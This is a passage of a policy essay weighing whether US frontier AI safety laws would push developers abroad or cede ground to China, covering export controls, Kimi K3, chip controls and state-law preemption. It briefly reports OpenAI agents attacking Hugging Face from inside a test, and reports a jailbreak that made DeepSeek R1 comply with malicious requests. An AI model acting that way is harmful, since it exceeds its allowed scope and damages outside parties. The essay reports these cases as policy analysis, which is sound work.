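Europe also had its own attractions for token issuers. Switzerland published guidance on token sales, Malta and Gibraltar passed laws to attract them, and Estonia let foreigners run companies there online. When the researchers left out these four places, as well as Britain and Cyprus, the estimate fell from about 14 extra sales a month to under 6. China's ban on token sales in September 2017, six weeks after the DAO Report, is another possible explanation. Removing Asia from the comparison group barely changes the result, but Chinese projects may still have moved to Europe. Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the report caused the shift.

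Moving abroad did not always work either. The messaging company Telegram, then based in Dubai, raised $1.7 billion for a planned token from investors around the world, including some Americans. In 2020 a federal judge in New York stopped it from delivering the tokens to anyone, including foreign buyers. Telegram abandoned the project and agreed to return more than $1.2 billion.

### Four features compared with frontier AI

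| | Encryption | Token sales | Frontier AI | Effect on an AI developer's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equipment | Ordinary computers | Almost none | Data centres full of scarce chips | Makes it harder |
| Delivery from anywhere | Yes | Yes | Yes | Makes it easier |
| Loss of the home market | No | Yes, if the seller obeyed the law | Depends on the statute | Makes it harder if the law covers sales |
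| State power to block the move | Weak | Very weak | Strong over chips, weak over people | Makes a complete move harder |

The biggest difference between these industries and frontier AI is the equipment they need. RSA could start in Brisbane with an office and two good cryptographers, and a token seller needed little more than a website and a lawyer. The National Research Council thought foreign competitors were more likely to emerge in software than in traditional manufacturing, because software needed less capital. On that reasoning, frontier AI is closer to manufacturing. The need for equipment becomes less of an obstacle to moving once a developer has a large data centre abroad, as OpenAI plans to in Abu Dhabi.

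Remote delivery, however, makes relocation easier for AI developers. A customer in Chicago can use a model on a server in Abu Dhabi as easily as one in Texas, so a developer that moved could still serve its old customers.

Whether a company that moves abroad can legally keep its American customers depends on the law. The encryption rule left the American market open to everyone, so RSA could sell one product at home and another abroad. Securities law made token sellers choose between obeying American rules and giving up American buyers. A testing law that covered every model sold in the US would give AI developers the same choice. They could lose far more by giving up American buyers, because many token sellers had buyers all over the world and no established business in America.

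The government could delay Sun with an inquiry, but it had no authority over two Australians working on their own code. Today it could probably stop a frontier developer from taking its chips and model parameters abroad. It would have more trouble blocking a developer that adapted RSA's plan by hiring foreign researchers to build a separate model, though those researchers would still need advanced chips.

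### An export rule is not a safety rule

A more basic weakness of the comparison with encryption is that the 40-bit rule limited only what companies could send abroad, so RSA needed an Australian product only for its foreign customers. A safety law would limit what a developer does at home, whoever its customers are, for instance by making it pass tests before it continues a training run. To avoid the law, the developer would have to move the training itself, which is far harder than opening a small foreign office. But it would also have more to gain from moving, because the law would affect every model it made.

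The June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models is a closer match for the encryption controls. Both restricted foreigners' access to an American product, and foreign competitors used both in their advertising. In 1999, Hoffman and colleagues found foreign companies' websites suggesting that buying American encryption meant red tape and weak security. The encryption case is therefore better evidence of what repeated export directives might do to American AI companies than of the effects of a testing law.

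The two kinds of rule can also differ in how much they damage the product. The 40-bit limit made security software so weak that a student could break it, so foreign customers had little reason to buy it. By contrast, an AI developer's customers lose nothing when it publishes a safety framework. A law that delayed each new model by a year would be more like the 40-bit limit, since customers would notice the difference and competitors could exploit it.

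Freethink's *Governing AGI* argues that the 40-bit limit undermined security everywhere, because companies did not want to maintain separate American and foreign versions and so the weaker standard spread. That is roughly what happened with Netscape's browser. But the same reluctance could help a safety law, because a developer that had to make its model safer for American customers would probably sell the same model in countries with no such law.

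## Kimi K3 and other Chinese models that anyone can download

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the parameters eleven days later, so anyone with enough chips could run a copy. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 104 billion of them at a time, according to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. A stronger version, K3.1 Pro, followed on 23 October, and Moonshot promised to publish its parameters by 4 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more computing used for training after the main run. The two models are the most serious challenge so far to the claim that frontier developers are few and American, which is step 3 of the argument for a single national law.

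### The lead in months and in points

Epoch AI finds that every model at the top of its capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the American lead ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in May 2026. That estimate deserves extra weight because developers could not have trained on two of its nine benchmarks, whereas the answers to public tests often end up in training data.

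K3 prompted much lower estimates. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, and the headline of Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks. That is too short, because K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released five weeks earlier. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, by the count of scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

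Other estimates fall in between. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by four months on average in early 2026, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A Mozilla report in September also put the lag at four months for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. DeepSeek's researchers thought in October that the best Chinese models were about three to six months behind. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes this estimate to The Information's reporting on the company's internal discussions, where the researchers had little reason to exaggerate.

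A model can look level with the frontier on benchmarks at launch and well behind it weeks later. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 at launch on an index that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. Flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than K3.1 Pro, at 58. Six weeks later, after new American releases, K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

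Scores on the Artificial Analysis index from different months also aren't directly comparable. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* gives K3's July score as 57.1, which is higher than its stronger successor scored in October, presumably because Artificial Analysis made the index harder in between.

All these figures compare released models. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for a month before its first customers got it, so the gap between the companies' internal models may be wider than the gap between their products.

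### A much larger gap in computing

China is further behind in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied Horinger, a site in Inner Mongolia that is one of the country's largest for AI. They identified the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated which Huawei chips would fill them. This gave an estimate of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000, or about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Of the other Chinese sites they reviewed in depth, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

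Horinger has seven per cent of Colossus 2's computing power, which is still enough to reach SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. At 40 per cent of their top speed, its chips would take about five weeks. Huawei would have to get chips in several buildings to work on a single job, which is difficult.

Horinger is also a poor guide to what Moonshot could use. According to Parekh's summary of reporting by The Information, Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and those chips were vital to training K3. K3 therefore depended partly on American chips, even though it casts more doubt than any other model on American control of the frontier.

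Washington has some leverage over Moonshot. The Commerce Department's November rule on remote computing gives existing data centres 90 days to get a licence, and Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Commerce can make Moonshot's next model slower and more expensive to train, but it cannot use the rule to make Moonshot test that model.

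### Is K3 at the frontier?

The answer depends on whether "frontier" means the best models or every model capable of a given harm. Hacking is the clearest example, because the British and American governments tested K3 for it in July. In the table, the American average on the first test comes from Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026), and the other results come from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in building working attacks from known flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine.

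| Test | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws exploited to run the attacker's own code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a company network | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Network attacks completed | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

This result ranks K3 well below the frontier. But the one attack it completed would have taken a human expert about 20 hours, and UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody gives it a way in. Many real companies would be harder targets, because the simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker. Ten attempts are also a small sample. Even a low success rate could be enough for a criminal, who can try many companies and needs to succeed only once.

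The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but customers get those models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests, so someone with an ordinary account might find K3 more useful for hacking than a stronger American model that refuses.

A law can leave Moonshot out for now if it is meant to cover only the very best models. But a law meant to prevent automated attacks on small companies has to cover Moonshot, because Chinese models are improving while the skill needed for such an attack stays roughly the same. In June, the best open-weight model at hacking was GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 of the simulated attack on average. K3 reached step 17 a month later.

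Moonshot seems to have recognised the danger. It says it removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the parameters (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). That should make the model worse at hacking at first, but anyone with the parameters and suitable data can train the skill back in.

### Applying state law to Moonshot

K3's training may have fallen short of the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training at six operations per active parameter per token, which is a word or piece of a word. With 104 billion active parameters, K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Moonshot used 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2, its 2025 model. If it used three times as many for K3, the main training run used less than a third of the threshold amount.

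SB 53 also counts the compute used in later reinforcement learning, so K3.1 Pro is closer to the threshold and may have crossed it. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Moonshot reports 65.7 per cent for K3.1 Pro, compared with 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. SB 53, which was written for frontier models, may therefore not cover one that competes with OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

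Moonshot's 2025 revenue was probably well below the $500 million at which the heavier duties begin. K3 may have raised the company's 2026 revenue, which will determine its status in 2027. But free downloads add nothing to a developer's revenue, so an open-weight developer can have an enormous number of users and stay below the revenue threshold. As with Mistral, California could not fine Moonshot if it crossed only the computing threshold.

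The RAISE Act also requires a link to New York. If a bank in Manhattan runs K3 on its own servers, the model is operating in the state, even if Moonshot doesn't know about the bank. If K3 also meets the computing threshold, the act probably covers Moonshot. But a court might not accept the bank's use of K3 as enough of a connection to New York to hear a case against Moonshot.

Moonshot charges American customers of its paid service in dollars, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro. Willison, a programmer who lives in California, tried the model through this service on the day it came out. Such sales probably let a state sue Moonshot over the service it sold there, but a claim about a copy that somebody else runs would be weaker.

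If an attorney general sued and Moonshot ignored the case, the court could enter a default judgment against it. The state could then try to collect any money that Moonshot held with American banks or payment companies, or that American customers owed it. Large hosting companies might owe it money because K3's licence, quoted by Willison (2026), requires a business that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in yearly revenue to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

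A judge could also order Moonshot to stop selling in the state. If it refused, the state could ask for help from American companies that Moonshot depends on, such as payment processors and app stores. But no American official could search Moonshot's Beijing offices or make its engineers testify.

European regulators have had this trouble with Clearview AI, an American company with no office in the EU that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet. Regulators in France, Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022. The Dutch regulator fined it another €30.5 million in 2024, saying that the earlier fines had not changed Clearview's conduct and that it would look into holding the directors personally liable.

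Italy has also tried to regulate a Chinese AI developer. In January 2025 its data protection authority asked DeepSeek what it did with Italians' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, and the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Italians could still download DeepSeek's parameters and run the model themselves without sending the company any data.

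### Copies that no order to Moonshot can recall

OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, was offering K3 from seven providers by 27 July, according to Willison. Most charged the same prices as Moonshot. An order closing Moonshot's service would not shut down the other providers, and Moonshot could not recall the copies of the model.

The US government could order Hugging Face, the American company that hosts K3's parameters, to take them down. This would stop some new downloads, but people who already had the files could keep and share them, and websites in other countries could go on offering them.

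K3's size does help regulators. Even compressed to four bits each, its parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 18 H100 chips. Few people own that much equipment, so most users must use a hosting company, and officials can easily find an American one. This advantage will shrink as developers train smaller models to imitate K3.

### Why the White House framework leaves open models alone

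Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the White House's August framework for testing models says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. The main reason is that the framework depends on cooperation before release, which developers offer partly to stay on good terms with the government. One person familiar with the discussions told Axios that "China doesn't care about that". Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework was never going to be the right tool for K3.

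The administration may also want open models to spread. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seems to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. He added that many of the best open models are Chinese, so leaving them alone largely means leaving Chinese models alone. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought this could help Chinese companies in a way the administration probably did not intend.

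### Tools aimed at American users and hosts

Officials can instead regulate the Americans who use or host Chinese models. Government purchasing is the easiest place to start, because a government can decide what it buys without any power over Moonshot. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want the US to build up its own open models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* reports that the chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American users, and warned that removing the models later would take years.

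A government purchasing ban can also affect what contractors do for private customers. A 2018 law bars federal agencies from contracting with companies that rely on certain Huawei equipment, even if those companies use it only for their private customers. A similar rule for K3 would force contractors to choose between the model and their federal business. Companies without government contracts could ignore it. Inspectors would also have trouble recognising a Chinese model that somebody had retrained and renamed, as Rio de Janeiro's city government did with one of Alibaba's.

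The Commerce Department has also considered using the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations to which Americans need a licence to send controlled goods, software or technology. Listing Moonshot would restrict what Americans could send to the company, but would not by itself forbid them to download what it had already published. Commerce listed Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in January 2025, and Americans could still download its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026.

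Restrictions on technology supply chains, which Commerce also weighed, reach American users more directly. In 2024 the department used such rules to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling or updating its antivirus software in the US. People who already had the software could keep using it, but it soon becomes useless without updates. A downloaded copy of K3, by contrast, would work just as well after a year without updates. Model parameters might also count as "informational materials", which are exempt under the emergency powers act that authorizes these rules.

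In 2025 the administration considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. No host can honestly guarantee that a model as large as K3 is free of flaws, so cautious companies would probably have dropped Chinese models. Some of their customers might then have bought access directly from Moonshot and sent it their data. They don't have to send Moonshot their data when an American company runs a copy of K3.

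The mildest proposal was a warning from the National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office against using Chinese models. The warning would not have been binding, but a company that ignored it might have had to explain that decision after a breach. Axios describes the administration's approach to Chinese open models as "far from resolved".

### Did chip controls keep China behind?

Those who think the controls worked can point to the shortage of Chinese chips. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will make about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. They expect big improvements by 2030 but think the controls restrict Huawei's most important ways of expanding. The Council on Foreign Relations warns against loosening the controls because it calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the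 country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

CFR also writes that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half of Nvidia's output. That looks exaggerated beside Somala and Bye's estimate. If Huawei is 25 times behind, a hundredfold increase would give it four times Nvidia's present output. CFR's claim would then hold only if Nvidia's own output grew more than eightfold. The shortage is serious even without this figure.

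Moonshot's behaviour supports the same view. It rented most of its Nvidia chips abroad, which it would probably not have done if it could get what it needed from Huawei. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next-generation model. DeepSeek's researchers thought the American lead could grow to nine months, though they attributed this to American companies' efforts to stop distillation rather than to chips.

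Others think the controls have sped up China's independence. According to DW, Chinese companies were short of the best chips, so they concentrated on open models built with "good enough" technology, and China went from as much as five years behind to a few months behind. Chinese engineers also learned to get more from each chip. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips now run popular models and have begun to train some. According to TechNode, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's newest chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models.

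Beijing is partly responsible for this. It wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and it has been blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy Chinese ones. American export controls helped by leading customers to buy from Huawei when they would probably have preferred Nvidia.

Both readings can be partly right. The controls have probably left China with far less computing power today and given it a stronger reason to build a supply that Washington cannot cut off. The second effect is harder to measure, because nobody knows how fast Huawei would have grown if Nvidia had been free to compete in China.

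Better evidence of how well the controls work may come soon. Foreign data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until about mid-February 2027 to get licences under the new rule. If Moonshot still releases its next big model on schedule, and really trained it on Chinese chips, the controls will look less effective than their supporters think. Moonshot could instead have used American chips, which Parekh says Chinese developers can still get in several ways, including leases through intermediaries.

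## The fight over a ban on state AI laws, and the argument from China

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop the states from regulating AI for ten years. The ban was one clause of President Trump's main tax and spending bill, which passed the House by one vote. The clause would have kept states and cities from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models or systems that had entered interstate commerce. They could still have enforced laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI like any other product.

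The clause would have preempted state AI laws without setting federal rules to replace them. Under it, California could not have enforced SB 53, which it enacted four months later. The state's suit against OpenAI might have survived, because it relies on consumer and nuisance laws that apply to every business.

Supporters often defended the ban by pointing to China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, as saying that the US should beat China by innovating faster and should not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". According to an article in Lawfare, a lobbyist complained that a "fractured, state-by-state system" would slow the country down, and advertisements for the ban warned against letting China get the upper hand. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, voted to remove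 the ban, although he had said that if America fell behind China on AI it would fall behind everywhere.

OpenAI had made the case in its March 2025 submission to the White House on a national AI plan. It described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and warned that state rules could weaken the economy and national security. It also complained that states could enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. It proposed a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government in place of state rules. Anthropic warned in its own submission that a shortage of electricity, rather than regulation, might force American developers to move abroad.

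The ban failed in the Senate. Cruz rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money, partly to fit the Senate's budget rules, but governors and attorneys general from both parties still objected. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version and then withdrew her support. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill, and Cruz voted with the majority.

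Trump kept using the argument from China, including in his December 2025 order against state AI laws. *The Most Likely Outcomes of Trump's Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Bateman and Leicht, 2025) argues that the order draws even more attention to Congress. The argument from China has also weakened federal oversight. According to *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* (Ferren), Trump withdrew a draft order in May 2026 because of fears that its 90-day review of new models would make American developers less competitive with China. The order he signed in June cut the review to 30 days.

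### Why rivalry might rule out regulation

The strongest version of the argument is that a safety rule slows only the American side. It takes time and money from the companies that obey it, and American law cannot make DeepSeek or Moonshot obey. The American lead is short, about seven months on average by Epoch AI's measure, so even a modest delay could use up much of it. On this argument, losing the lead would do more damage than the rule could prevent, because the best models will help determine which country has the stronger army, the safer networks and the faster research.

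The argument depends mostly on that last claim. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen calling Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Someone who believes this can agree that a rule would prevent serious accidents and still oppose it.

Amodei, who supports regulation, has accepted much of this reasoning. In early 2025 he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that the argument that China would jump ahead if the US slowed down "is absolutely correct". If the two countries were evenly matched, he said, both would rationally keep developing AI because it is so valuable to their economies and armed forces. He concluded that the US should widen its lead so that it could regulate without falling behind.

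Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, applies the China argument only to rules on frontier development, not to rules on domestic uses of AI. He calls regulation that slows only Western developers "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution". In his view, rules on development would bind only the countries that keep their promises. Others could see whether a democracy was complying, but nobody could check an authoritarian state.

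He also rejects the comparison with banking behind proposals for government supervisors to watch frontier developers from the inside, as bank examiners do. Koonin replies that a bank has to put up with its examiner because it needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI developer that found supervision intolerable could "relocate, distribute, or open-source". Relocation is the least convincing of these, since the president could probably stop a developer from taking its chips abroad. A developer could spread its training over several countries, but Congress could write a law that applied to American companies there. Open-sourcing the model is a more serious possibility because nobody can undo it, though the company would be giving away the product it sells.

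Koonin's claim that AI development leaves nothing for an inspector to see is true of small models, which a person can train on rented computers, but Epoch AI's satellite study of Horinger showed that it describes frontier training poorly.

Despite this, Koonin wants the US to regulate frontier developers. He would make them keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and make these available in confidence to a government body. He also sees merit in letting that body require a developer to reduce a risk before it becomes a crisis, which California cannot do under SB 53. He argues against licensing that requires approval before release, and against exaggerated hopes for what one country can achieve, but his paper gives little support to a ban on state laws with nothing to replace them.

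### How long a lead lasts

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that the case for deregulation depends on three false assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow development enough to matter, and that being first makes a country safer overall.

Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index as evidence against a lasting American lead. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank during 2024 from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3. Abiri attributes the narrowing to falling computing costs, published research, leaks and researchers who change jobs.

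The MMLU figures make the change look larger than it is, because by the end of 2024 the best models answered about nine in ten questions correctly, which left little room for one to beat another. Measured in months, the American lead has grown and shrunk but has not disappeared. No American model stays ahead for long, but American companies keep releasing better ones, and a supporter of the race could fairly call that a lasting lead.

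Abiri's evidence is stronger against the plan he sums up as "win first, tidy up later". That plan depends on the US getting so far ahead that it can safely start regulating. If Chinese developers always stay a few months behind, the US will never reach that point, and the argument against regulating this year will apply equally next year.

The same evidence also weakens the case for relying on one country to bind the frontier. If Congress had blocked every American model that could attack a small company's network by itself, a Chinese developer would probably have released such a model some months later. Companies could have used those months to repair their systems. But if capabilities spread as quickly as Abiri says, an American law can delay a dangerous capability by about the length of the American lead, and can prevent it only if other countries act too.

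### What rules cost in time and money

Most of Abiri's evidence that rules cost little comes from other industries. One example is the "sandbox" run by Britain's financial regulator, in which companies test new products under supervision. The sandbox cut the average time to get authorisation by 40 per cent. That figure compares a quick regulator with a slow one, so it doesn't show how companies would have done with no regulator. The regulator also chose which companies could take part, so they may have been better prepared than the rest.

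Abiri's example from medicine arguably supports the other side. The US drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 months after Congress reformed the process, starting in 1992, which shows that a regulator with clear deadlines and enough money can work much faster. But a frontier model that waited 9.9 months for approval would probably reach customers after a Chinese equivalent. Abiri accepts that bad rules can do harm, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs.

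There is less evidence from AI itself, but it is more useful. Abiri reports that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's Ernie Bot for roughly six months, but that most leading Chinese models later passed review within weeks, once companies had standard paperwork to fill in. In the US, the June 2026 directive kept Fable 5 off the market for nineteen days. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely thirteen days after its restricted release. None of these reviews is known to have stopped research.

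No frontier developer seems to have published what SB 53 costs it. The best-known estimate for rules of this kind is in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten that openly favours such rules. The post guesses that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities, have yearly budgets of $5 million and $15 million. It raises the figure to $25 million for a large company, which would pay higher salaries. It puts the likely cost of training GPT-6 at $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would cost at most a thousandth as much as training.

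People who worked at AI companies told Alexander that the real burden would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested it would equal about one per cent of training costs. He adds another one per cent for rules that safety advocates might ask for next, such as outside audits. On his figures, a ten-to-one American advantage in computing power would fall to about 9.8 to one. He equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years of progress, so the loss would amount to about three to six days of progress.

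Those figures are guesses, and the result depends heavily on the size of the training run. If a run cost $1 billion, $25 million of testing would be 2.5 per cent of it. Even so, rules like SB 53 would shorten the lead by more than a month or two only if the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Alexander thinks rules on the use of AI could damage America's position more than rules on its developers. He expects China to compete mainly by quickly using slightly weaker models in factories, schools and weapons. A law such as Colorado's 2024 act, which would have required impact assessments from ordinary businesses, could discourage thousands of them from adopting AI. Someone who worries mainly about China therefore has reason to prefer a testing duty for a few rich developers over paperwork for every school and hospital, even if Koonin is right that rules on use are easier to enforce.

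Chip sales could matter far more than either. Alexander cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that selling advanced Nvidia chips to China could cut the American advantage in new computing power to about two to one. In the same week of December 2025, Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China and signed his order against state AI laws. The Center for AI Safety's *Trump’s preemption executive order* covers both decisions. The calculation was about a newer chip, so it does not apply exactly to the H200. Still, a government that feared losing the lead above all else would be unlikely to approve the sales.

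The wrong rules can also waste effort without making anyone safer. Amodei writes in his June 2026 essay that Anthropic has seen this with its own voluntary safety policy. He thinks that if a company commits to a rigid list of requirements, items that hardly matter are very likely to take up 95 per cent of the work (a figure that is presumably rhetorical), while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. Such mistakes would be harder to fix in a statute, because amending one through Congress is much harder than rewriting a company policy.

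### Does getting there first make a country safer?

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, gives a good example of why a short lead can matter. In April 2026 the company gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. The paper argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into American infrastructure.

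Abiri answers that speed without safeguards soon gives rivals the same abilities. He expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term and biological weapons easier to build after that. He fears that companies would eventually deploy systems that nobody controls. Some of this is speculative, but OpenAI's July 2026 accident supports part of it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, another American company, from inside an OpenAI test, and the American lead over China did not protect Hugging Face.

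The Firefox example does not count against regulation either. The bugs got fixed because Anthropic held the model back from the public and let defenders use it first, which a law could require. The lead gave defenders time to fix the bugs, but they would have had less time if Anthropic had rushed to release the model.

### China reviews its models too

Chinese developers do face rules. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that every AI service open to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, before launch. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed this filing, 446 of them that year, according to official figures in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

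Chinese developers even face something of a patchwork of local regulation. Local regulators had registered another 435 applications that run on models already on file. Wu (2025), in *Techno-Federalism*, finds that local governments have been central to carrying out and experimenting with China's AI policies. The comparison with American states is limited, because Beijing can overrule a city far more easily than Washington can overrule California.

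These rules have not stopped the industry from growing. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, notes that Chinese AI companies took off after Beijing regulated AI. Private companies have dominated both the development and deployment of models since 2023, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape*. But growth after regulation does not prove that the rules were harmless, and Beijing had also softened them. When it issued its rules on generative AI in July 2023, it dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement and its unrealistic demand that everything a model produced be true. Abiri sees the same fear of falling behind in both Washington and Beijing.

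China's reviews are a poor match for American safety rules in what they look for, because they are partly political censorship. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, a light registration duty turned into a licensing system as officials began to withhold approval until a model satisfied them on safety and on what the government calls "core socialist values". A chatbot that talks freely about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre would fail even if it were safe in other ways.

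The system also has not made Chinese models reliably refuse dangerous requests. When CAISI tried a common jailbreak on a 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, the model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic, which cites this test, adds that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. The filings are therefore weak evidence that China is reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

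China's own rules do help answer the argument from China, though. That argument is about speed, and a company that waits six months for a censor loses as much time as one that waits six months for a safety test. The comparison is limited mainly because the Chinese rules apply to services for the public, so a developer can presumably go on training and using a model internally while it waits for approval. China's experience suggests that a government can review public models before launch without crippling its industry, but it is little evidence of what would happen if a government regulated training.

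Beijing could adapt its existing review system to cover safety instead of building a new one. Compliance Week argues that this would require only new standards for what triggers a review and what evidence developers must file. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* also describes the existing system as easy to adapt. It reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed, though Moonshot's plans for K3.1 Pro were an exception.

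Graylin and Rosenwasser go further and deny that China is sprinting at all. Their best evidence is that Beijing discouraged its own developers from buying the H200, a better chip than they could get at home. This is hard to reconcile with a race to build the most capable model by next year, but it would make sense for a country preparing for a contest of 10 or 20 years. They also write that if American caution ever depended on Chinese caution, "the reciprocity had already been there". This is too generous, since Beijing built its system mostly to control what Chinese people read, and American developers have no assurance that China would slow down if they did.

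The US could also put some pressure on Chinese developers itself. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes requiring every model, Chinese or American, to pass the same safety tests before anyone can offer it on the American market. American companies could then not complain of unequal treatment at home. A Chinese developer such as Moonshot could still sell an untested model in other countries, but American hosting companies would have to refuse to host it.

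### Going slower because one is ahead

A lead over China can also be a reason to regulate, because a country that is ahead can give up some time and stay ahead. Amodei said in his ChinaTalk interview that if the US were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its own models safe. He preferred to get the lead through export controls, which hold China back, because speeding up American research leaves less time to be careful. He admitted that the plan might be futile.

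A national law would matter to this plan because American developers also race against each other. Even with a seven-month lead over China, a company that is two weeks ahead of a rival in San Francisco may lose its customers to that rival if it pauses to run more tests. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Western companies "can all be brought under the same law", so each could wait knowing that the others had to wait too. He did not think this was possible between the US and China.

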